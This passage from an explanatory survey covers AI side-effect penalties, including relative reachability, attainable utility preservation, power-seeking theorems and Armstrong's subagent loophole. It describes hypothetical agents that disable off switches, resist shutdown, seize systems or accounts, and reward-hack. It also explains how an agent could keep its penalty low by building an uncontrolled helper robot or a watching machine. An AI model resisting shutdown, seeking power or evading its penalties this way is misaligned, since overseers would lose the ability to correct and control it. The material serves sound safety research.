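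This repair doesn't cover everything. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalised as soon as it opens the door. One step later, the baseline includes the open door and the vase's predicted fall, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and no credit for closing it. Under the inaction baseline, the door never opened and the vase is intact, so closing the door lowers the penalty.

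For this reason the 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline, and Krakovna told AXRP that she no longer considered the stepwise baseline a good choice. But closing the door is also offsetting, just like putting the vase back on the belt. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a step towards buying food. A good baseline would let the agent undo the effects of its subgoals but not the results of its assigned goal. Neither inaction baseline does this, because the stepwise one removes the incentive for all offsetting and the other encourages both kinds.

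Krakovna and colleagues proposed leaving the distinction to the task reward. If the agent received a reward in every state with an intact vase, it would have a reason to keep the vase intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in those states. Many tasks also lack a distinct finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid shutdown, and that goal may be worse than offsetting.

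Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the further difficulty that no designer could list every benefit of a goal in a reward. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, for example, the benefits include everything the cured people go on to do. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent could not offset anything that follows from the goal state, but could offset other effects. They leave open how this would work for tasks without a goal state.

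The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant with time. After an agent has worked for ten years, the baseline is a world in which it did nothing for ten years. By then, other people have made plans around what the agent did, so Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes could do severe harm. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent choose a policy for a limited period and compare it with inaction over that period. The agent could then close the door on its way out, but it would have no reason to undo last year's work. Effects that appear only after the period ends would still not be penalised.

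Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. The 2020 paper treats it as whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. This seems fair for a person eating sushi, but much less so for a driver who lets go of the wheel. On a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash that would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so an agent with the stepwise baseline isn't penalised for spilling it. The inaction baseline has a similar problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Choosing between "safe" and "default" means deciding what the agent is responsible for, which is a value judgement that measuring the environment can't settle.

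*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal for a different reference point, an agent that always delegates to a human. It was a standard for judging performance, but it would suit the moving car example better than inaction does. It requires somebody who can take over at every step.

### Staying able to do the next task

The 2020 paper also gives a reason for caring about lost options. Side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for remaining able to do tasks that nobody has yet assigned:

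r_extra(s_T) = λ · D · Σ over i of F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s_T)]

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and the paper gives all possible goal states the same probability. N_i(s_T) is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal from the current state s_T. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the paper treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at each step.

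On its own, this reward encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a two-state world. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from the first state to the second and can't go back, but the agent can instead hold it in the first. Holding it there earns more whenever F(first) > (1 − γ) · F(second). With γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to hold the world still unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

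They solve this by imagining a reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have reached the goal. If doing nothing would have let the person eat the sushi, the reference agent can't complete any task that needs the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. In the formula, the exponent N_i(s_T) is replaced by the larger of N_i(s_T) and N_i(s'_T), where s'_T is the reference agent's state.

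The paper defines an interference incentive precisely. Set the task reward to zero. If any policy then earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does, the extra reward creates an interference incentive. The paper proves that the version with a reference agent creates none in a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one possible outcome. The proof is short. The larger of N_i(s_T) and N_i(s'_T) is at least N_i(s'_T), and γ is below 1, so

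γ^max(N_i(s_T), N_i(s'_T)) ≤ γ^N_i(s'_T)

The right-hand side is what the agent would get for that task by following the baseline. Summing over all tasks and time steps shows that no policy can beat the baseline.

In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so the theorem covers both. For relative reachability, the theorem follows almost immediately, because the penalty is never negative and is zero for an agent that does nothing. It would also hold for any other distance measure with those two properties. The theorem is therefore evidence for the baseline but gives little reason to prefer reachability to other measures.

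The definition also doesn't cover agents that have a task. Filan pointed out that it specifies only which policy is best when there is no task reward, not how the penalty ranks the others. Krakovna agreed that this mattered and said she had no good answer.

Chance events cause another problem. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do both, it has to compare the outcome of its actions with what would have happened without it on that particular occasion, not with an average over occasions. A simulator can replay the same random numbers with and without the agent, but nobody can do that in the real world.

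In the experiments, agents that calculated the future-task reward exactly behaved as the theory predicted. Without a reference agent, they interfered with the sushi in every episode, and with one they never did. They also avoided side effects in puzzles where the agent had to collect coins without trapping boxes against walls. Agents with only a reversibility reward trapped the boxes, because collecting a coin is irreversible and they lost that reward whether or not they trapped boxes. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, an agent that used a small neural network to estimate the future-task reward averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward. On the sushi test, agents using the network interfered an average of 0.05 times per episode when they had a reference agent and 0.64 times when they didn't.

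### Which goals this limit excludes

Relative reachability penalises an agent for destroying options in pursuit of a goal, for example by breaking things, deleting files that it can't restore, or using up a resource for good. The agent can still pursue such a goal if the task reward is high enough. This is intentional, because some useful tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the value of the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

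The penalty doesn't block a harmful goal if the agent could reverse the harm. Suppose an agent changes the password on someone's account and keeps the new one. The owner has lost the account, but the agent can still reach every state, including those in which the owner has access again. With γ = 1 the penalty is zero, and with γ just below 1 it is tiny, even if the agent never restores the owner's access. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that such methods protect the agent's options rather than other people's.

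The formula also doesn't penalise gaining power. It counts every increase in reachability as zero, so if the warehouse robot could seize the loading system and later hand it back, its penalty would be close to zero and no value of λ would stop it. The 2019 paper reports a small example in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost reachability disabled the switch, because shutdown was part of the baseline and staying on added options without adding a penalty. Agents penalised for any change in reachability, up or down, left the switch alone.

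The penalty could create a goal of resisting shutdown. Suppose people decide to switch a robot off because of something it did. In the baseline, the robot stays idle and they leave it running. Shutdown would put almost every state out of the robot's reach, so preventing shutdown lowers the penalty. The theorem about interference doesn't rule this out, because it covers only an agent that has no task.

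Even for irreversible harm, the size of the penalty depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose the designer lists 99 places where an intact vase could stand, but describes a person only as alive or dead. With γ = 1, breaking the vase removes 99% of the reachable states, while killing the person removes 50%. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from human feedback. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She hoped that agents would learn suitable features from ordinary tasks, and that designers could then define the measure over those features.

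Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how to measure deviations. The penalty in their chemical plant example counted kilograms of waste but ignored toxicity. An impact penalty can likewise ignore whether an effect is good. If an agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its task, people would want it to do so, but the penalty would discourage it. A designer can build values into the measure by choosing what it counts and how heavily, but may specify those values wrongly.

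*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) drops the general measure and has the agent learn from feedback which effects people dislike. The designer sets how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid those effects. For example, if a robot would take ten times as long to push a box around a rug, the owner may prefer a dirty rug. This method treats good and bad effects differently, but the agent has to cause some damage, or ask somebody, before it learns what to avoid. It is therefore better suited to minor damage than to catastrophes, which the paper excludes from its scope.

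Relative reachability has stayed close to the gridworlds in which Krakovna and colleagues tested it. The exact version compares every pair of states, and a room with only 20 objects that can each be whole or broken has about a million states and a trillion pairs. The ideas behind the method have spread further. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) has robots consider the expected effort of later tasks when planning the current one. In one test, a robot moved a block straight to a free area, which took slightly more effort, because leaving it in the nearer spot would have obstructed the next task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline that Krakovna had given up, on the grounds that it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction.

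The most influential successor is attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalises the agent for becoming either better or worse at achieving them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method and adjusts λ while the agent runs, so the designer doesn't have to set it in advance.

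## Attainable utility preservation: limiting the pursuit of power

Relative reachability penalises an agent for losing options but not for gaining them, so a robot could seize a loading system with almost no penalty. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty that counts gains as well as losses. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals if it acted, and how well if it did nothing for one step. The penalty grows with the absolute difference between the two estimates.

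Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ be the null action and R(s, a) the task reward. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The agent chooses actions to maximise the sum of these scores over time. AUP uses the stepwise baseline, doing nothing for one step, so it has that baseline's problem with the open door and the wind.

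### One step by hand

Suppose the warehouse robot has two auxiliary goals: keeping flowers in the vase and stacking crates at the far end of the building. If it does nothing now, it could later collect 4 points for flowers and 6 for crates, so the scale is 4 + 6 = 10. If it drives through the vase, the flower goal drops to 0, while the crate goal rises to 6.5 because the robot ends up closer to the crates. The penalty is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, or 0.45 after dividing by the scale. The table repeats this calculation for the other actions, using invented inputs and λ = 1.

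| Action | Task reward | Flowers | Crates | Penalty / scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow route | 0.8 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Drive through the vase | 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Seize the loading system | 1.5 | 7 | 15 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The robot takes the slow route. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be zero for seizing the loading system, because doing so makes the robot better able to achieve both auxiliary goals. Seizing the system would then have the highest score, 1.5.

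Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, since multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies both the penalty and the scale by ten. Adding a constant to every attainable value, however, changes the result. If every value were 10 points higher, breaking the vase would still change them by 4.5, but the scale would be 30 and the result would fall from 0.45 to 0.15. Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide by the penalty of a mild action instead, which removes the effect of the constant.

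The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues think of design as a repeated game in which the designers specify a reward, watch how the agent behaves, and correct the reward. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken a machine it needs to achieve the right goal. The researchers argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to come with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to achieve the right one. A broken machine, for example, hampers every goal that involves making widgets. In one of their test environments, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect, though none of them described it.

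### Power as a shared subgoal

Turner uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, machinery and staying switched on all provide it. Because power helps with almost any final goal, a designer can expect an agent to have gaining power as a subgoal, even without knowing which final goal it has learned. Gaining power raises the auxiliary values, so the penalty applies whatever the power was for.

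The same reasoning applies to the stolen password, which relative reachability did not penalize. Taking over somebody's account increases what the agent can do, and AUP penalizes that increase.

Turner proved a more general version of this for an early form of the method in 2018. If an action changes how well an agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. Roughly, an action that helps the agent achieve its goal makes some high-scoring observation more likely, which also helps with any other goal that gives that observation a high score. But that version used every computable goal as an auxiliary goal, while a real agent has a short list, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the list includes the affected goal.

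An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so all its auxiliary values are zero. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, preventing the shutdown raises all these values and should incur a large penalty. The penalty also discourages an agent from switching itself off when nobody asked it to, because that would reduce the values to zero.

The formula above misses this, though, because it compares the action with only one step of inaction. Suppose an agent has two steps to disable its off switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step it stays on. After doing nothing once, the agent could still disable the switch on the second step, so its attainable value has hardly dropped. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling the switch at once incurs a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount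 factor of 0.996. They therefore simulate several more steps of inaction after both the action and the step of inaction, and compare the auxiliary values at the end. This requires a model of the environment that can predict the shutdown.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. In Options, an agent that takes the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner irreversibly. In Damage, a person walks back and forth across the agent's path. In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. It can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished. Offset is the example of the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should let it pass.

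They compared the full method with versions that each changed one feature, with relative reachability, and with a standard agent with no penalty. The AUP agents used a λ of 0.67 and 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
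| AUP without a model of the environment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead. The version that learned without a model disabled the off switch because it used the one-step comparison. The version that penalised only losses also disabled it, which is direct evidence for penalising gains as well.

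The results are less informative about the auxiliary goals themselves. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. They claim AUP's advantage is that it doesn't have to compare every pair of states. They also expected a few auxiliary goals related to the task to work better than random ones in more complex settings. For instance, an agent that had already learned to handle vases and to clean could use those skills as auxiliary goals in its next job, and would then be penalized for breaking vases or making a mess.

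### A larger test, and language models

The benchmark SafeLife turns Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, into a game with billions of possible states. An agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking near it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, described AUP as promising but in need of more research before anyone could use it in environments this large.

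In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used AUP with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected images of the game. They trained a neural network to compress each image to one number and reconstruct the image from it. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody knew what it stood for. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could increase the number, then 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty.

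The tasks were to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red cells, and the reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent. The unpenalised agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO.

| Task | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent | Side effects compared with the unpenalised agent |
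|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

A much simpler penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the start, led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks. Nothing moves by itself in those tasks, so this penalty measured almost the same thing as the side-effect test. But the agent consistently earned less reward with it than with AUP, and on the task with randomly appearing cells it usually earned none because it wandered erratically.

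The size of the benefit depended on the levels the researchers happened to generate. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects, compared with 28% in the table. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

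These experiments show that AUP can protect things the designer never mentioned. They hardly test its effect on power, because a SafeLife level contains no other agents to take power from. Turner said that his argument about power didn't apply to SafeLife, where people can act only through the agent.

The gridworld agents learned their auxiliary values as a table with an entry for each state and action, and the SafeLife agent learned them with a small neural network. Nobody can calculate how well a language model that handles somebody's email could achieve each of a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists this as one of three limits of the original method, along with the lack of a principled way to choose λ and the lack of a guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable values with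 scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action.

In one test, a language model played text adventures in which people had labelled the unethical choices. Five weaker models scored each action on criteria such as honesty and harm. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the unrestrained player had a violation rate of 21.5% and averaged 54.0 points. With a target rate of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the average was 55.5 points. The difference in points was well within the variation between runs. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the average was 39.5 points, only slightly above the 35.0 that the baseline actions earned.

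The method works with current models, but it no longer measures power automatically. A gain in power raises the penalty only if an overseer notices it and changes its score, so somebody again has to decide what the overseers should look for. The paper also warns that the method, which controls a long-run rate of violations, is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a successful seizure of power would probably be one.

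### From less power to no catastrophe

Turner's case for AUP as protection against disaster rests on what he called the catastrophic convergence conjecture. He conjectured that if an agent's goal conflicts with what people want, the optimal policy (the best possible way of pursuing that goal) will tend to cause a catastrophe because the agent has an incentive to seek power. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. If catastrophes come from seeking power, an agent with no incentive to gain power should have no incentive to cause one.

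He based the conjecture on two claims. The first is that people can still achieve much of what they value as long as they keep control over the future. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only if it wants the power for its own goal. In 2020 he put the probability of the conjecture at 70%. Assuming it was true, he was 85% confident that an agent would not cause a catastrophe if it achieved its goal without gaining power. The probability that the conjecture is true and that such an agent would not cause a catastrophe is therefore about 60%. This estimate applies to the idea of not gaining power, not to any particular formula for it.

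Part of the support comes from theorems about power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a prominent one, published by Turner and others in 2021. Under this theorem, most ways of shuffling a set of rewards among the possible states produce a reward function that favours keeping options open. For example, if one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and the rewards for the four rooms are shuffled, the best room is behind the second door three times out of four. But training doesn't shuffle rewards at random, so the theorem doesn't show how often a trained agent will have a goal of this kind. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and argues that they apply to this one.

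*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the evidence as proof for optimal policies, analytical argument for learned goals, and measurements in gridworlds. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) acknowledges that an agent might also dislike power for its own sake, but suggests that agents could still tend towards power on balance if this dislike is no more likely than an attraction to power.

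The evidence from language models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared those scores with the models' preferences. Models of all sizes moderately preferred non-coercive power, while larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and the models it tested are now well out of date. If the pattern holds, AUP would often penalise harmless power, because its formula can't distinguish it from coercive power.

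Preventing unaligned agents from seeking power might not prevent catastrophe, even if such agents usually seek power. In the Alignment Forum discussion *Human values are complicated and fragile*, a reader pointed out that Turner's conjecture is worded too weakly to support his argument. The argument requires that whenever an optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. Turner conjectures only that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe for that reason, so some catastrophes could have other causes.

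Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without giving the AI any more power. Turner accepted that such cases exist and offered one himself, an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war, but he claimed that agents have little incentive to cause such disasters deliberately. That may be true, but a careless agent could still cause one by accident. AUP with a broad set of auxiliary goals might still penalise the release of the virus, since a pandemic would change what the agent could achieve. That protection would come from the penalty on side effects, not from the conjecture.

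There is also reason to doubt that unaligned goals usually lead to catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most published examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified objective, are benign. *The Veto Variable* mentions one such example, a Tetris-playing agent that paused the game forever to avoid losing. These examples are weak evidence against Turner's conjecture, which is about the best possible policies in the real world and excludes games like tic-tac-toe. But they do suggest that the danger depends on how capable the agent is and what it can reach.

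### Gaining power that the penalty does not measure

The remaining step, from a small penalty to a small gain in power, can fail because a capable agent could deliberately gain a lot of power while keeping its penalty small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival. Turner described an agent that builds a machine to watch it. Whenever the agent acts as if it is pursuing survival, the machine intervenes to keep its chances of surviving at their original level. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes for its real goal, and the penalty stays near zero because its measured ability to survive hasn't changed.

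He proposed using the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to do better at its task, and it couldn't hide that improvement from the penalty, because the penalty would measure its ability to earn the same reward. He also stopped penalising losses and left an action's immediate reward out of the penalty, so that the agent could still make progress. In the Correction gridworld, this version disabled the off switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas the original version without a model did so at any λ up to 1.

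Krakovna objected that this gives up the protection against side effects. Breaking a vase doesn't make an agent worse at moving boxes, so the penalty wouldn't discourage an agent rewarded for moving boxes from breaking one. In her laboratory example, the penalty would discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at designing viruses, but not from letting a virus escape. She also suspected that such an agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ.

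Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked what it would mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager whose boss orders a lot of paperclips this month but forbids any increase in production capacity. Shah replied that he understood the example only because the boss had said what was forbidden, and even then he wasn't sure whether the manager could repair a broken machine or switch to better steel. Turner called these good questions but still had the intuition that pursuing a goal differs from becoming more able to achieve it. The difficulty is serious for any long task, because almost every useful intermediate step makes the agent more able to finish.

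Using the task reward also leaves open the loophole of a second system that acts on the agent's behalf while restricting the agent itself.

### Starting with a high λ and lowering it

In the gridworlds, the scaling term gives λ an upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's score for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. As λ gets small, side effects return. Turner and colleagues therefore favour the usual procedure of starting with a high λ and lowering it.

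The warehouse example showed that this can fail even with tiny steps. Turner worked out in 2020 when it succeeds, and a simplified version of his argument needs only three numbers. Suppose every plan has a value between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0 and no impact. Some acceptable plan has value u and impact I, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least k · I. The acceptable plan beats doing nothing when λ is below u / I. A catastrophic plan can be worth at most 1, so it can't beat the acceptable plan while

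λ > (1 − u) / ((k − 1) · I)

Between these two values of λ, the agent acts without causing a catastrophe. The range exists whenever k · u is greater than 1. If u is 0.4 and catastrophes have ten times the impact (k = 10), the upper end of the range is six times the lower end. A designer who halves λ at each step can't miss a range this wide, but one who divides it by ten could.

The same rule applies to the warehouse robot. Seizing control had 60 times the impact of the slow route, so there was a safe range when seizing control was worth 12.5 times as much as the slow route, but not when it was worth 125 times as much.

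The designer doesn't need to list the catastrophic plans or know how much the agent overvalues them, as long as value has an upper limit. But the argument assumes that the impact estimate is right about every catastrophe. An agent with the watching machine could seize power with an estimated impact near zero, which would make k smaller than 1. The first value of λ also has to be safe, and Turner suggested basing it on the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip.

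The SafeLife experiment raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training instead of lowering it. Turner and colleagues explain that an agent facing a heavy penalty from the start would learn to do nothing before it learned the task. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving. Raising λ is reasonable in a simulation, where early damage does no real harm, while lowering it is meant for an agent that could already do serious harm.

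### Agents far more capable than people

The scaling term becomes a problem as an agent grows more powerful, because it shrinks the penalty for further gains. Seizing the loading system raised the robot's attainable values by 12, and because the scale was 10, the penalty was 1.2λ. For an agent with a scale of 1,000, the penalty for the same gain is 0.012λ. The formula also penalizes gradual gains less than sudden ones. An agent that increases its attainable values a hundredfold in one step incurs a penalty of 99λ. If it does so in 463 steps of 1% each, measuring each step against its new position, it incurs about 4.6λ in total.

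Turner saw that the scaling weakened the penalty for powerful agents, and proposed dividing the penalty by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing, rather than by everything it could achieve. His 2018 version divided by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, so splitting a plan into smaller steps didn't reduce its penalty.

Another difficulty is that a very capable agent may have little measurable power left to gain. If it could talk its way out of almost any confinement, its attainable values are near their maximum even while it is confined, and escaping barely changes them. Turner thought an agent might raise its attainable value from 50% to 90% of the maximum just by being more useful to its designers, while going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power from people. The penalty for the second change would be smaller, even though it is more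 dangerous.

A version of AUP that worked would also restrain good agents. Turner acknowledged that it would probably prevent an AI from protecting the world against dangerous AIs, since that takes a lot of power.

He later added a note to several of his posts on the method to say that they wrongly treat reward functions as specifying goals. He had come to see reward as closer to a setting for how strongly each piece of experience changes the system during training. The distinction matters less for the planning agents in the gridworlds, which calculated the penalised score and chose the action sequence that maximised it. The SafeLife agent received the penalty only as part of its training reward. It learned to disturb fewer green cells, but the experiment doesn't show that it acquired an aversion to gaining power, or that it would behave the same way in a world where power was available.

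## The helper robot: goals pursued through another agent

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what one agent could achieve. If that agent builds a second robot, AUP treats the robot as part of the agent's environment, and the robot's abilities affect the penalty only if they change what the agent could achieve. In 2020, Armstrong showed how an agent could get around the penalty by building a subagent, a second system that acts on its behalf, to do what the agent would be penalized for doing itself.

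### Two buttons and a pile of parts

The main example in Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) is a gridworld with a blue button and a red button. The task gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button, and closeness to that button represents power that the agent shouldn't have. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so an agent d turns from the red button has an attainable value of γ^d for the auxiliary goal. Armstrong doesn't specify γ, but if it is 0.9, the agent's starting position 8 turns away has a value of 0.43.

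The short route to the blue button passes beside the red one, and the long route takes 28 turns. Suppose the penalty uses the inaction baseline and counts only gains. Nothing in this world moves unless the agent acts, so the baseline stays at 0.43, and the agent incurs a penalty whenever it is fewer than 8 turns from the red button. With a high penalty weight λ, the agent takes the long route, and the task reward is worth 0.9^28, or about 0.05.

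The parts of another robot lie next to the agent. If the agent assembles them, the helper can take the short route and reach the blue button in 9 turns, so building it is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. If construction takes 5 turns, the whole plan takes 14, and the reward is worth 0.9^14, or about 0.23. The table shows the agent's attainable value at each stage of the plan, with the penalty not yet multiplied by λ.

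| Move | Agent's distance from the red button | Attainable value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent assembles the helper without legs | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent installs a fixed program | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent attaches the legs and switches the helper on | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing, and the helper starts walking | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Helper passes beside the red button | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Helper steps on the blue button | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
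| *For comparison: agent passes the red button itself* | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The program makes the helper wait until the agent is clearly not heading for the red button, and then go to the blue button without stepping on the red one. The agent has to install the program before the helper can move. A nearly finished robot that the agent could still reprogram would add to the agent's power, because the agent might send it to the red button.

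For the same reason, the helper must be unable to take orders from the agent. If the agent could order the helper south as it passed the red button, the agent would be one turn from the auxiliary reward, and its attainable value would rise to 0.9. The agent avoids the penalty by giving up control over the helper, and it loses nothing here because the helper has the same goal.

The helper must still avoid pressing the red button. If the button blocked the short corridor, the agent could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting for the helper to step on it. The agent's attainable value would rise as the helper approached, and so would the penalty. The agent itself must not even become more able to press the button. The helper's restriction is much weaker, since a robot can gain a great deal of power without using it to press the button.

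The stepwise baseline removes even this restriction. The penalty compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing, so once the agent does nothing, the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. The agent only has to avoid a penalty while building the helper, and a simpler program is enough for that. The helper stays still for two turns and then does whatever the agent wanted. The delay gives the agent a head start, so its best way to reach the red button is still to walk there itself.

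An earlier version of the example makes the gain in power more obvious. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along a corridor can teleport from then on, and teleporting is the only way to reach the red button. The penalised agent zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest alcove at all times. If it can build a helper, it stops walking, and the helper goes straight into an alcove and teleports to the blue button.

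### How the measurement goes wrong

The trick doesn't depend on the layout of the corridors. Whether the agent builds a subagent or does nothing, AUP calculates each attainable value as if the agent then pursued the auxiliary goal. So the agent can program a subagent to dismantle itself if the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, and to work on the task otherwise. For every auxiliary goal i,

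Q_i(s, build) = Q_i(s, ∅)

In the calculation, the agent always turns to the auxiliary goal and the subagent always dismantles itself, so building the subagent makes no difference. But the agent never actually turns to the auxiliary goal, so the subagent keeps working. The proof assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action and that the subagent can see which policy the agent is following.

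Armstrong thought the construction was the part of his argument most open to criticism. With many auxiliary goals, a half-built robot would probably change the attainable value of some of them. He had examples where an agent can find a sequence of moves without a penalty, but no proof either way on whether it always can. But the agent only needs a lower penalty than it would get from its other ways of doing the task. In a variant of the gridworld where the long route also ends near the red button, building the helper incurs a smaller penalty than any other plan that presses the blue button, so a heavy penalty favours building it.

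AUP penalizes losses as well as gains, which makes the plan harder. Suppose the helper has no legs, so the agent has to give up its own. The agent can no longer walk to the red button, so its attainable value falls to zero and it incurs a penalty for the loss. It can avoid this by making the helper obedient, but if the obedient helper gets too close to the red button, the agent incurs a penalty for the gain. Armstrong's solution is a helper that would obey but always makes sure it needs exactly as many turns to reach the red button as the agent would have needed in the baseline. This restricts the helper considerably. With several auxiliary goals, the helper would have to be capable enough to balance all of them.

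The AUP penalty relies on the assumption that "the agent" is one fixed thing, which fails when the agent can build other agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI, a standard theoretical model in which an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. The boundary between the two never moves, so "what the agent can achieve" has a definite meaning. A real agent is part of the world it acts on and can build other agents out of that world. *Embedded Agency* points out that such an agent has to avoid creating intelligent subsystems or else keep them weak, contained or aligned with its own goals. When a subsystem's abilities don't count toward the AUP penalty, the agent instead has an incentive to create a powerful one.

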